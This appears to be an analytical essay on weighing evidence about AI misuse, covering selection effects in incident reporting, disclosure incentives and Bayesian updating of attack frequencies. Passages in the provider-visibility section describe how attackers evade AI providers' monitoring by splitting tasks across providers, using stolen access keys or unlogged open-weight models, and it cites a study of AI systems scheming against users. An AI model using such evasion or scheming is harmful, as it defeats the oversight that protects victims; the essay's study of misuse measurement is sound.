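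The number of victims doesn't help show whether the attacker was skilled. If 17 separate skilled attackers had each succeeded, their ratios of 1.125 would multiply to about 7. Here one person attacked all 17 organisations, and was either skilled in every attack or in none. Anthropic nevertheless concluded from this case that the old assumptions linking an attacker's sophistication to an attack's complexity "no longer hold when AI can provide instant expertise". That conclusion needed evidence about how skilled the attacker was.

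Even together, the cases don't show that an unskilled person ran a whole attack. The seller seems to have lacked skill but is not known to have attacked anyone, and the extortionist attacked many organisations but may have had plenty of skill.

A third case in the report comes closer. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, earning money for the regime. According to Anthropic, they seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. They carried out a complete fraud and sustained it over time, apparently without the main skill it required. The main alternative explanation is that skilled colleagues were helping them. Even if they had no such help, the case is about holding a job, and applying it to network intrusion would require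 a further argument.

A convincing case of an unskilled attacker would need evidence from outside the attack about how skilled the attacker was. A criminal trial might provide it by revealing the attacker's education, old messages and earlier failed attempts. Investigators could also give the attacker's exact tools to people with no training and see how many made any progress against a copy of the target.

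### Dangers that stayed small

Failures in most-likely cases should count too, and two events in October 2026 look like candidates. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes.

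If AI lets criminals turn a newly announced flaw into mass attacks within days, the PHP2Shell flaws gave them a very good opportunity to do so. Yet by 26 October there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, so the flaws were usable and somebody was trying to use them.

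Several other factors, or confounders, could have produced the same result. The alarm itself made people take precautions. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and other sites may have installed the fixes unusually fast. Five days is also a short time, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden doesn't cause a visible wave of attacks.

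Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, without precautions, the chance of mass attacks within five days was 80% if AI attackers are as fast as people feared and 20% if they are not. If any such attacks would have been reported immediately, the absence of reports would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which counts against the fear. Now suppose that precautions halved both chances, and that only half of any mass attacks would have been reported by 26 October. The chances of a report drop to 20% and 5%, so the likelihood ratio rises to 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.84, and the absence of reports is hardly evidence against the fear.

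The other event was an Iranian influence campaign. On 8 October OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind this campaign and a Russian one (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operators posted AI-written comments on social media that appeared to draw little attention. Anyone who had expected fluent AI text to win large audiences for state propaganda might count this as a failure in a most-likely case.

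This was probably not a most-likely case, though. Most comments on social media draw little attention, whoever writes them, so even someone who believes AI is persuasive should have expected this result. The accounts may have had few followers, the platforms may have limited their reach, or OpenAI's ban may have cut the campaign short. Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence, since people can read a comment without responding to it.

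How successful a campaign looks also depends on which outcome is measured. The same Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. By that measure the campaign did reasonably well, although getting an article published doesn't mean anybody believed it. Some of the Russian campaign's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Its operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they also ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

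Someone determined to save a theory can always find another confounder. Levy warns of this danger in studying cases that don't fit, and recommends deciding in advance what evidence would count against the theory. For the PHP flaws, a fair test would be to follow the websites that neither installed the fixes nor limited access. If most of them were still untouched after several months, precautions could not explain it, and people who expected AI-driven mass attacks would have to lower their estimates of how fast attackers can move.

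## How does the choice of what to publish distort the record?

The lack of reported mass attacks after the PHP flaws was weak evidence, partly because many attacks never become public. An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, works out what happened, records it and decides to tell others. Some kinds of incident are much more likely than others to get that far, so selection effects distort the public record.

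### Five filters

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with five main filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. The report must then fit the database's definition of an incident. The paper covers AI harm in general, but the invented haulage intrusion illustrates how the filters apply to misuse.

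The theft passes the detection filter only if the haulage firm notices that somebody copied its customer database. Intruders who copy files quietly and leave may never be detected, and most failed attempts aren't detected either. Victims nearly always notice ransomware, because the attacker has to announce it to get paid.

Attribution means recognising that AI played a part. The forty questions were on a server that the attacker had rented, so a firm that searched only its own machines would have recorded an ordinary break-in. This filter removes many cases in which AI helped a person behind the scenes. Malware that calls an AI model is easier to recognise. Many incidents are never investigated deeply enough to determine whether AI was involved, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*. Even a clear trend in attacks may be due to AI or to something unrelated, as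 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

Cases drop out of the record when their evidence disappears. A firm may wipe and rebuild its servers before anyone copies the logs. Wei and Heim (2026) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

The disclosure filter removes incidents whose records never reach somebody who will report them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with the victim's revenue and industry and the type of incident affecting which ones do.

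Even mandatory reporting leaves incidents out of the record. Ali and Hicks found through freedom-of-information requests that British operators of essential services reported 30 cyber incidents under a mandatory scheme in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 serious incidents in its 2024 reporting year. The two counts cover different periods and organisations, so they don't show that operators broke the law. The scheme applies only to incidents that significantly disrupt a service, so operators may not have to report a spy who only copies files.

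Finally, the report has to make it into a database. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most seemed to submit articles they happened to read. They could easily miss a story in a Polish trade paper. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, but it groups articles in four-day windows, so it may count a later article about an old incident as a new incident.

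The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic case has a 90% chance of passing each of the five filters and a quiet case has a 30% chance. The dramatic case then has a 59% chance of reaching the database and the quiet case a 0.24% chance, so a threefold advantage at each filter makes the dramatic case 243 times as likely to be included.

Even severe incidents can go unpublished. Mengesha and colleagues give terrorism-related incidents only a moderate chance of inclusion, because governments suppress some of them for national security reasons.

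### What AI providers cannot see

AI providers can establish more easily than others that an attacker used AI, because their own logs show it. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters, and run it on a private machine where no provider keeps logs.

Attackers can also split the work between providers, so that each company sees only what looks like ordinary office work. One might be asked to fix a program, another to translate a polite email, and a third to sort a list of businesses by revenue.

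Some attackers use other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic caught this one, but a provider can't know how many similar campaigns it has mistaken for normal use.

These gaps probably hide the more careful attackers, and the gaps may grow. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open-weight models offer similar value for money, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. A provider could then report fewer cases every year while misuse increased. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards against it. The safeguards may have stopped some attackers and driven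 others to models that Anthropic can't monitor, but Anthropic can't tell from its own logs how many stopped and how many moved.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

A provider that finds a case still has to decide whether to publish it. Anthropic's stated reason for publishing is that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It also hopes that other developers will learn to recognise similar patterns.

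Publishing also makes a provider look vigilant and its model look powerful, and it can support policies the company wants, as critics said of the GTG-1002 report. These motives favour some cases over others, though they don't make a report false. A provider gains much more from reporting a sophisticated spy than from reporting a teenager with a clumsy phishing email. The published cases are also successes for the provider. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case in its September report, but a company can only disrupt what it finds, so the report doesn't show what share of attackers it catches.

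Embarrassment and legal risk discourage publication. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and healthcare, and found that people and companies often cited legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Companies also exploit loopholes, such as when some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting rules and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

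Secrecy can be reasonable, because details of a misuse case might help the next attacker. Wei and Heim also expect competition to discourage AI developers from sharing information voluntarily.

Companies seem reluctant to report on themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the filings that the companies involved had made to America's securities regulator. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. The regulator requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so they can easily leave out harm that costs them nothing.

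The victim of an attack usually wants less attention, while a security firm usually wants more. Because different organisations have these motives, they don't cancel out, and the attacks most likely to be published may be those that a security firm can describe without naming the victim.

### What researchers find in their own data

Several recent studies have looked for these distortions in their own collections. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents and found real harm in 184 (38%). But 285 of the events were weaknesses that researchers had reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks and accidents, of which 179 involved real harm. If researchers had published twice as many of these reports and demonstrations, with the same rate of harm, the overall figure would have dropped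 to about 24%, even though agents would have been no safer.

A few prolific publishers can also change the result. In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent itself acted, and 24% of these involved real harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share involving real harm rose to 40%. They conclude that "counts track who publishes" and add that reports seldom mention protections that worked. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

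Which collection of incidents someone reads can even affect whether they worry mostly about spies or criminals. Espionage accounted for 36% of the attacks that America's cybersecurity agency chose to describe in its 2024 advisories. In the British data that Ali and Hicks obtained, all five cyberattacks on healthcare in England that met the reporting threshold were ransomware.

News reports have their own biases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours sudden, legally visible events over slow harms such as dependency. It also includes no first-hand accounts from children. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which studies how organisations respond to incidents, covers only what they announce or what courts, regulators and journalists reveal.

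Social media also distorts the record. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts on X about AI systems that seemed to be scheming against their users. Its cases lean towards dramatic behaviour that technically literate people noticed and were free to share. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that estimating how much higher would require AI developers' internal data.

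Changes over time are also hard to read. Reports can arrive months after the event, so recent months look quieter than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this delay, and uses Google search data to separate increases in harm from increases in public attention. Counts of banned accounts partly reflect how much a provider spends on detection, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so a company that hires more investigators may ban more accounts even if misuse has fallen.

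Most of these studies can show the direction of a bias but not its size, because measuring the size requires a complete count for comparison. A nearly complete count exists for self-driving car crashes, since American rules require companies to report certain crashes. Companies reported 526 in 2024 and 975 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found only four matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for each year, so the database captured less than 1% of the reported crashes and missed the increase. Most of the additional crashes damaged only property, which may explain why journalists ignored them.

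Nothing comparable exists for AI misuse. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, they found one in 2023 and three in 2024. The telecoms company Verizon counted 134 security incidents of all kinds at large financial organisations in 2024. Nobody knows how many of those involved AI, so the true number for that year could be anywhere from about 3 to 134, or higher, since Verizon doesn't hear about every incident.

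### When only the most striking case appears

Anthropic picked its September 2026 cases as "the most notable and novel" activity it had found, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". That choice is sensible because defenders need to know about new methods, but anyone who takes such a case as typical will overestimate what most attackers can do.

The most striking case also tends to become more striking as the number of cases grows, even if the attackers don't change. If the cases are independent, and each has a probability F(x) of causing no more than x in damage, then:

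chance that the worst of N cases causes no more than x = F(x)ᴺ

Suppose that the chance of an attack costing more than x thousand euros is 1/x. Then half of all attacks cost more than €2,000, and one in a hundred costs more than €100,000. The table shows the median cost of a single attack and of the worst attack in a year.

| Attacks in the year | Median attack | Median worst attack |
|---|---|---|
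| 10 | €2,000 | €15,000 |
| 100 | €2,000 | €145,000 |
| 1,000 | €2,000 | €1.4 million |

If a provider published only the worst case each year while the number of attacks grew from 10 to 1,000, readers would see the damage rise almost a hundredfold. They might conclude that attackers had become far more capable, although the typical attack still cost €2,000. The same would happen if the number of attacks stayed constant but the provider found more of them.

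How fast the worst case grows with the number of attacks depends on how common very large cases are. If the chance of an attack causing at least a given amount of damage halved with every additional €1,000, the worst of 10 attacks would typically cost about €4,000 and the worst of 1,000 only about €10,500.

A record-breaking case may reveal little about whether attackers are becoming more capable or just more numerous. To tell the difference, readers need to know how many cases the publisher chose from and what the ordinary ones looked like. Anthropic supplied some of this information when its staff scored 832 banned accounts and groups and gave GTG-1002 the highest score.

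### How publication changes the likelihood ratio

Selection affects the weight of a report even if every word of it is true. Suppose that cases of some kind of attack arise independently at an average rate of λ a year, and that each has a probability q of appearing in a published report. Published cases then arise at a rate of λq a year. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is exp(−λq), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λq. So:

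chance of at least one report in a year = 1 − exp(−λq)

The table compares a rate of 5 cases a year with a rate of 50.

| Chance that a case is published (q) | Chance of a report if λ = 5 | Chance of a report if λ = 50 | Likelihood ratio for 50 over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 8.1 |

A report is stronger evidence of a high rate when publication is rare. If half of all cases become public, a report is almost certain whether there are 5 cases a year or 50, so readers learn very little from one. If only one case in a hundred becomes public, 5 cases a year will usually produce no report, so a report suggests that there are many more. However rare publication is, 50 cases are at most ten times as likely as 5 to produce a report.

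Openness is still better for readers overall, because they can count the reports instead of knowing only that at least one exists.

The ratio of 8 applies only for a reader who knows q, and hardly anyone does. If a reader thinks q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01, the average chance of a report is 48% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.4. This is much closer to 1.1 than to 8 because the report is also evidence about q. If the two rates start out equally likely, a report raises the probability that q is 0.5 from 50% to 81%, and at that value the report is almost no evidence about the rate. Even a reader who was 90% sure that q was 0.01 would get a ratio of just 3.3.

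False reports weaken the result further. At the lower rate, with q at 0.01, a true report appears in about one year in twenty. Adding a 5% chance each year of a false report would lower the ratio from 8 to 4.4.

A bigger difficulty is that q may change with λ, because the first attack of a new kind is news and the fiftieth may not be. If attacks become ten times as common and each is a tenth as likely to be published, λq stays the same and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This may have happened with self-driving cars. Reported crashes nearly doubled while the database had four incidents in each year, although four is too few to prove much.

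### What silence shows

The same formula shows how much evidence a year without reports provides. If q is 0.5, the chance of no reports is 8% with 5 cases a year and practically zero with 50, so a year without reports almost rules out the higher rate. If q is 0.01, the chances are 95% and 61%, so a year without reports is only 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

Companies choose whether to publish, and their choice can be evidence. The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who withholds information. The argument assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know every seller has the information.

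Imagine five AI providers that found 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious cases of misuse last year, and customers who prefer fewer. If all five kept quiet, customers would assume the average, which is 2. The providers with 0 and 1 would therefore gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 3, so the provider with 2 would publish as well. That would leave two providers with an average of 3.5, and the one with 3 would publish. Customers would then know that the last silent provider had 4.

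Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this chain can break. Outsiders often can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose there are five more providers that have never looked for misuse, and that they also average 2 cases each. If the providers with 3 and 4 known cases now stay silent, customers see seven silent providers with an average of about 2.4 cases. Those two providers look better than they would if they published, so they have no reason to publish. The provider with 2 cases still has a reason to, because its count is below that average.

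Dye's explanation fits AI misuse well. Outsiders can seldom see how hard a provider looks for misuse, and a provider that barely looks can truthfully say it has found none. Milgrom's assumption that sellers can't lie is also doubtful here, because customers can't check a claim of zero cases. Some customers may even take a long list of cases as a sign of vigilance, which would give providers a reason to publish more. A provider's silence is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and Anthropic's regular reports don't show that Claude attracts more misuse than a rival model whose maker publishes nothing.

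A lack of published incidents would be more informative if the provider had promised to publish on fixed dates and to state how many accounts it had examined, even when it found no misuse. Two new laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, don't require this. They oblige some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the reports to be made public. Outsiders will still struggle to tell a company with no incidents from one that has reported several to a regulator.

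## How much should one event raise the estimated frequency?

An analyst who hears of a new attack usually has to consider a wide range of possible rates, some of which seem more likely than others, rather than just two, such as 5 and 50 cases a year. In the standard calculation for rare events, the analyst starts from that range and works out how far one event should shift the average.

### The calculation

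Suppose the events are attacks in which an AI agent shuts down a hospital, and an analyst expects 0.05 of them a year, or one every 20 years. All the hospital figures here are invented. The calculation again assumes a Poisson distribution, with independent attacks at a steady rate. The analyst's uncertainty about that rate takes the form of a gamma distribution, a curve over all positive values with a shape parameter a and a rate parameter b. Its mean is a/b. If k events then happen in t years, Bayes' rule gives another gamma distribution with this mean:

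new estimate = (a + k) / (b + t)

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, interpret the parameters intuitively. Before collecting any data, the analyst expects *a* events in *b* years, and a larger *b* means the analyst is more certain. The formula then adds the new events to *a* and the new years to *b*.

Here are two analysts who both start from 0.05.

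| Analyst | a | b | 90% range for the yearly rate | After a year with one attack | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0002 to 0.19 | 0.136 | 0.045 |
| Confident | 5 | 100 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.059 | 0.0495 |

Both analysts would have put the chance of an attack that year at just under 5%, so the attack surprises them equally. But the unsure analyst nearly triples the estimated rate, while the confident one raises it by less than a fifth. The unsure analyst thought the rate might be close to zero or as high as one attack every five years, and the attack is evidence for the high end. The confident analyst had already ruled out most of the high rates.

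When t is short compared with b, the extra time hardly matters, and one event multiplies the estimate by about:

(a + 1) / a

That is 3 for the unsure analyst and 1.2 for the confident one. If a were 0.1, it would be 11. The size of the change therefore depends on how much evidence supported the old estimate, so two people who started with the same estimate and accept the whole incident report can still disagree about how much to change it.

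A quiet year lowers the unsure analyst's estimate by 9% and the confident analyst's by 1%. After the attack, both need 19 quiet years to get back to 0.05, because both originally expected one attack in 20 years.

Analysts can easily leave the time without attacks out of the calculation, because they tend to revise estimates after an attack rather than during a quiet period. If the unsure analyst last made an estimate five years ago, t is 5 and the new estimate is 0.10 instead of 0.136.

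Engineers use a gamma prior partly because it keeps the estimated rate above zero no matter how many years pass without an event. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden disconnections on a power grid, used four years of records. Dividing failures by years would have given a rate of zero for every wind farm that had not yet failed. With a gamma prior, those wind farms keep a small positive rate, while the estimate for a source with 53 recorded failures depends almost entirely on the data.

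Doubts about the report make the increase smaller. If the unsure analyst is 83% confident that the attack happened as described, the new figure is 0.83 × 0.136 + 0.17 × 0.045, or 0.12. These figures are rates of published attacks, so if many attacks never become public, the true rate is higher.

### Where the earlier estimate comes from

One way to find a and b is to ask an expert for a best guess and a range. In an example from *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009), a bank's expert expects 0.5 losses a year and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. A gamma distribution with a ≈ 3.4 and b ≈ 6.8 fits both answers. A year without losses then lowers the estimate to 0.44, and a year with one loss would raise it to 0.56.

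When a kind of AI attack is new, it is partly uncertain whether AI can carry it out at all, and tests can reduce that uncertainty before any attack happens. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews such evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measured how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone who read that in June had less reason to be surprised by a real attack that used this ability in the autumn.

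In the hospital example, suppose that if AI agents can shut down a hospital, the rate of such attacks has a = 5 and b = 50, a mean of 0.1 a year. An analyst who has seen no tests thinks there is a 50% chance that agents can do it, and so estimates 0.05. A colleague who has watched an agent do it on a realistic copy of a hospital's network estimates 0.1. Then a real attack happens within a year, and both now estimate 6/51, or 0.118. The analyst's estimate has more than doubled, while the colleague's has risen by 18% because the colleague made most of the change after the test.

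Tests can't supply the whole prior, because they don't measure how many people want to attack hospitals. They also tend to be easier than real attacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. But nobody was defending those networks, and the model started from inside them.

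Evidence from real use is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level. Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding flaws, or people may simply have been looking much harder, since the project that gave companies access to the model also came with up to $100 million in credits. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

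The estimated frequency should also depend on who has access to the models. In later tests, AISI found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If that gap holds, an ability that only selected organisations have in April could be available to anyone by the end of November. An estimate for the following year should allow for that before any incident occurs.

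Engineering models are another source of priors, and they can make an estimate far too firm. Nuclear companies calculate how often a reactor's core will be damaged by listing the combinations of failures that could cause the damage and estimating how likely each one is. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) collects the figures for three new designs, which range from 1 to about 7 accidents per 10 million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had had eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

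If a regulator had entered the lowest of those figures as a = 1 and b = 10 million, the eight accidents would have raised the estimate ninefold but left it almost 600 times lower than the observed rate. New designs may well be safer than the old ones that failed, but Raju found it virtually impossible to close a gap this large with any reasonable assumption about improving safety.

Raju thinks such calculations fail because they treat failures as independent. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. A threat model that multiplies the chances that an attacker succeeds at each step has the same weakness, since one better AI model may make every step easier.

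### Learning from smaller events

An estimate that depends on one disaster is very uncertain, so American nuclear regulators also began to study near misses. They set up a programme for this in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed for 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 "precursors", events that could have formed part of a chain leading to severe core damage. For each they estimated the chance that it would have ended that way, given what had already gone wrong. In outline:

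estimated rate = sum of those chances / reactor-years of operation

An accident that happened counts as 1, and a near miss that had a 10% chance of becoming one counts as 0.1. This method gave an estimate of between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, later recalled that such a high figure had been controversial. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate, so that one accident roughly doubled it. Much of the rest came from two near misses, a fire at Browns Ferry and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco, neither of which damaged a core.

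That result is much steadier than any estimate based on the accident alone. Even so, the report's preface includes the question of whether, in early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected once every 4 years or once every 100.

Analysts of AI misuse could count near misses in the same way. If AI agents got deep into three hospitals' systems in two years before staff cut them off, and the chances that the intrusions would shut down the hospitals had been 30%, 10% and 10%, the estimate would be 0.5 shutdowns in two years, or 0.25 a year. But these near misses are hard to find, because a hospital that stops an intruder may tell nobody. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, have resident inspectors, and their operators face severe penalties for hiding events. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance with the reporting rules as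 "virtually absolute".

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used smaller attacks to estimate the probability of one as large as September 11, 2001. The attacks that day killed 2,749 people in New York, while the next deadliest attack in their database killed about 500. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed September 11, and fitted several curves to the number of deaths in the more serious ones. They calculated a chance of between 11% and 35%, depending on the curve, that at least one attack in those 40 years would be as large as September 11.

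They got a similar answer using only attacks from before September 11, so someone who had done this calculation in August 2001 would have had little reason to change the estimate much in October. The estimate already drew on hundreds of attacks with ten or more deaths, which makes it more like the confident analyst's than the unsure one's.

But that confidence depends on the curve continuing smoothly from ordinary attacks to enormous ones. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a September 11-sized event at 37%. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest of these attacks and got about 4%. He also doubted that an operation that took as much planning as September 11 belonged in the same distribution as the rest. The same doubt would apply to using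 hundreds of small AI-assisted frauds to estimate the chance of an attack on a power grid, because the people who commit such frauds may have little in common with the people who would attack a grid.

Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more, from 4% to 94%. Much of that spread came from the number of attacks they assumed, which ranged from 400 a year in their most optimistic scenario to 10,000 in their most pessimistic.

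### When the rate keeps changing

Everything so far has treated the rate as constant, and the Fukushima accident shows how much depends on that. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the rate of core meltdowns just before and just after it, using four statistical models:

| Model | Before (per 10,000 reactor-years) | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, accident data only | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8% |
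| Constant rate, gamma prior from an engineering study | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8% |
| Rate with a steady trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3-fold |
| Old data discounted | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44-fold |

The 8% increase in the gamma model is consistent with the formula. The prior counted as one accident and there were nine earlier accidents on record, so a was 10. The multiplier was therefore about 11/10, reduced slightly by another year of reactor operation.

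Discounting multiplies both a and b by a number below 1 each year before adding the new data. The mean a/b stays the same, but a shrinks, so the next event has more effect. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated this number at 0.814. At that rate, an accident in 1989, the last on their list before Fukushima, would have kept only about 1% of its weight by 2011.

The 44-fold increase is hard to take at face value, and the paper's own abstract gives a factor of ten, which is still far more than 8%. The larger figures depend on the claim that reactors had been getting much safer before 2011, which researchers dispute. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, whereas *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found a significant drop in the rate of accidents and lesser incidents after Chernobyl. The two studies used different lists of events. Escobar Rangel and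 Lévêque's list also includes early experimental reactors, which makes the past look more dangerous and the improvement steeper.

For AI there is much less doubt that conditions are changing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a rate that gives almost a sixfold increase in a year, and the next two models it reported on were well above that trend. Longer tasks in a test don't translate directly into more attacks, but the rarity of attacks on hospitals by AI agents in 2024 mostly reflects what that year's models could do.

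The next table discounts the confident analyst's evidence (a = 5, b = 100) by different amounts just before the attack.

| Share of old evidence kept | a | b | After a year with one attack | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100 | 0.059 | 0.0495 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50 | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.136 | 0.045 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.367 | 0.033 |

Once the confident analyst's evidence has fallen to 10% of its original value, that analyst should be as unsure as the other one. This takes a little over three years if evidence loses half its value every year. An analyst with a long, reassuring record can therefore be right to react strongly to a single attack if that record mostly covers systems that attackers no longer use.

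The same discounting also makes the attack count for less over time. If the unsure analyst halves the weight of all earlier evidence each year, the estimate falls below 0.05 after four years with no attack, compared with 19 years without discounting. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the right weight for reactors from data, but there are too few AI incidents to do the same. An analyst therefore has to choose a weight and should check whether a different choice would change the decision.

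Discounting makes an estimate less certain but doesn't raise it. An analyst with good reason to think the rate has doubled should double the estimate without waiting for an attack, for example by halving b. The confident analyst would then expect 0.1 attacks a year, and one attack would raise that to 0.118. Expecting growth raises the estimate but makes an attack less surprising, whereas the reactor models that had estimated falling risk needed the most revision after Fukushima.

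A serious event can also lower the later rate, because people respond to it. The near-miss programme's estimate fell from 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 to 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection. Two years is a short period, and later changes in method make the longer trend hard to interpret. Still, an estimate made the day after an attack on a hospital will soon be too high if all hospitals fix the weakness within a month.

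### Clusters and copies

Mohler objected that terrorist attacks don't occur independently at a steady rate, because one attack makes others more likely over the following weeks and months, and outside events can set off several at once. AI misuse probably clusters in the same way, since attackers can copy a method or share a tool, and Anthropic has reported that GTG-1002's way of working spread widely.

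When events are clustered, it is hard to decide how many to count in k. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju counted three accidents, because each reactor contributes its own years of operation to the total, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted one. Raju's conclusion about the industry's figures holds either way, but the choice can matter a great deal when there are fewer events.

Suppose somebody releases a new attack tool and attacks shut down four hospitals within a month. If the unsure analyst counts four independent attacks, the estimate rises to 4.5/11, or 0.41 attacks a year. If the analyst counts one outbreak, the estimate is 0.136 outbreaks a year, which must be multiplied by the average number of attacks per outbreak to give attacks a year. If each attack inspires 0.5 further attacks on average, those inspire 0.25 more, and so on, adding up to one extra attack for every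 original one. Outbreaks then average two attacks, and the long-run estimate is 0.27 attacks a year.

The short-run estimate is quite different because the same assumption implies that an original attack is followed by about one more on average, probably soon. A hospital deciding whether to cancel staff leave this month should use that figure, and one planning its security budget for the next decade should use 0.27. Investigators would have to find out whether the four intrusions shared a tool, an attacker or a software flaw to decide whether to count them as four attacks or one outbreak.

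## How can one case be combined with figures on how common misuse is?

The hospital examples used invented rates because nobody has measured the real ones. Few of the existing figures on AI misuse measure prevalence, meaning how common a kind of misuse is in a stated population over a stated time. An analyst can still combine these figures with what a case shows, after working out what each figure counts.

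The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic data on AI-enabled crime as limited. Most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, not from surveys of whole populations. The effect of AI on the number of cyberattacks is unknown.

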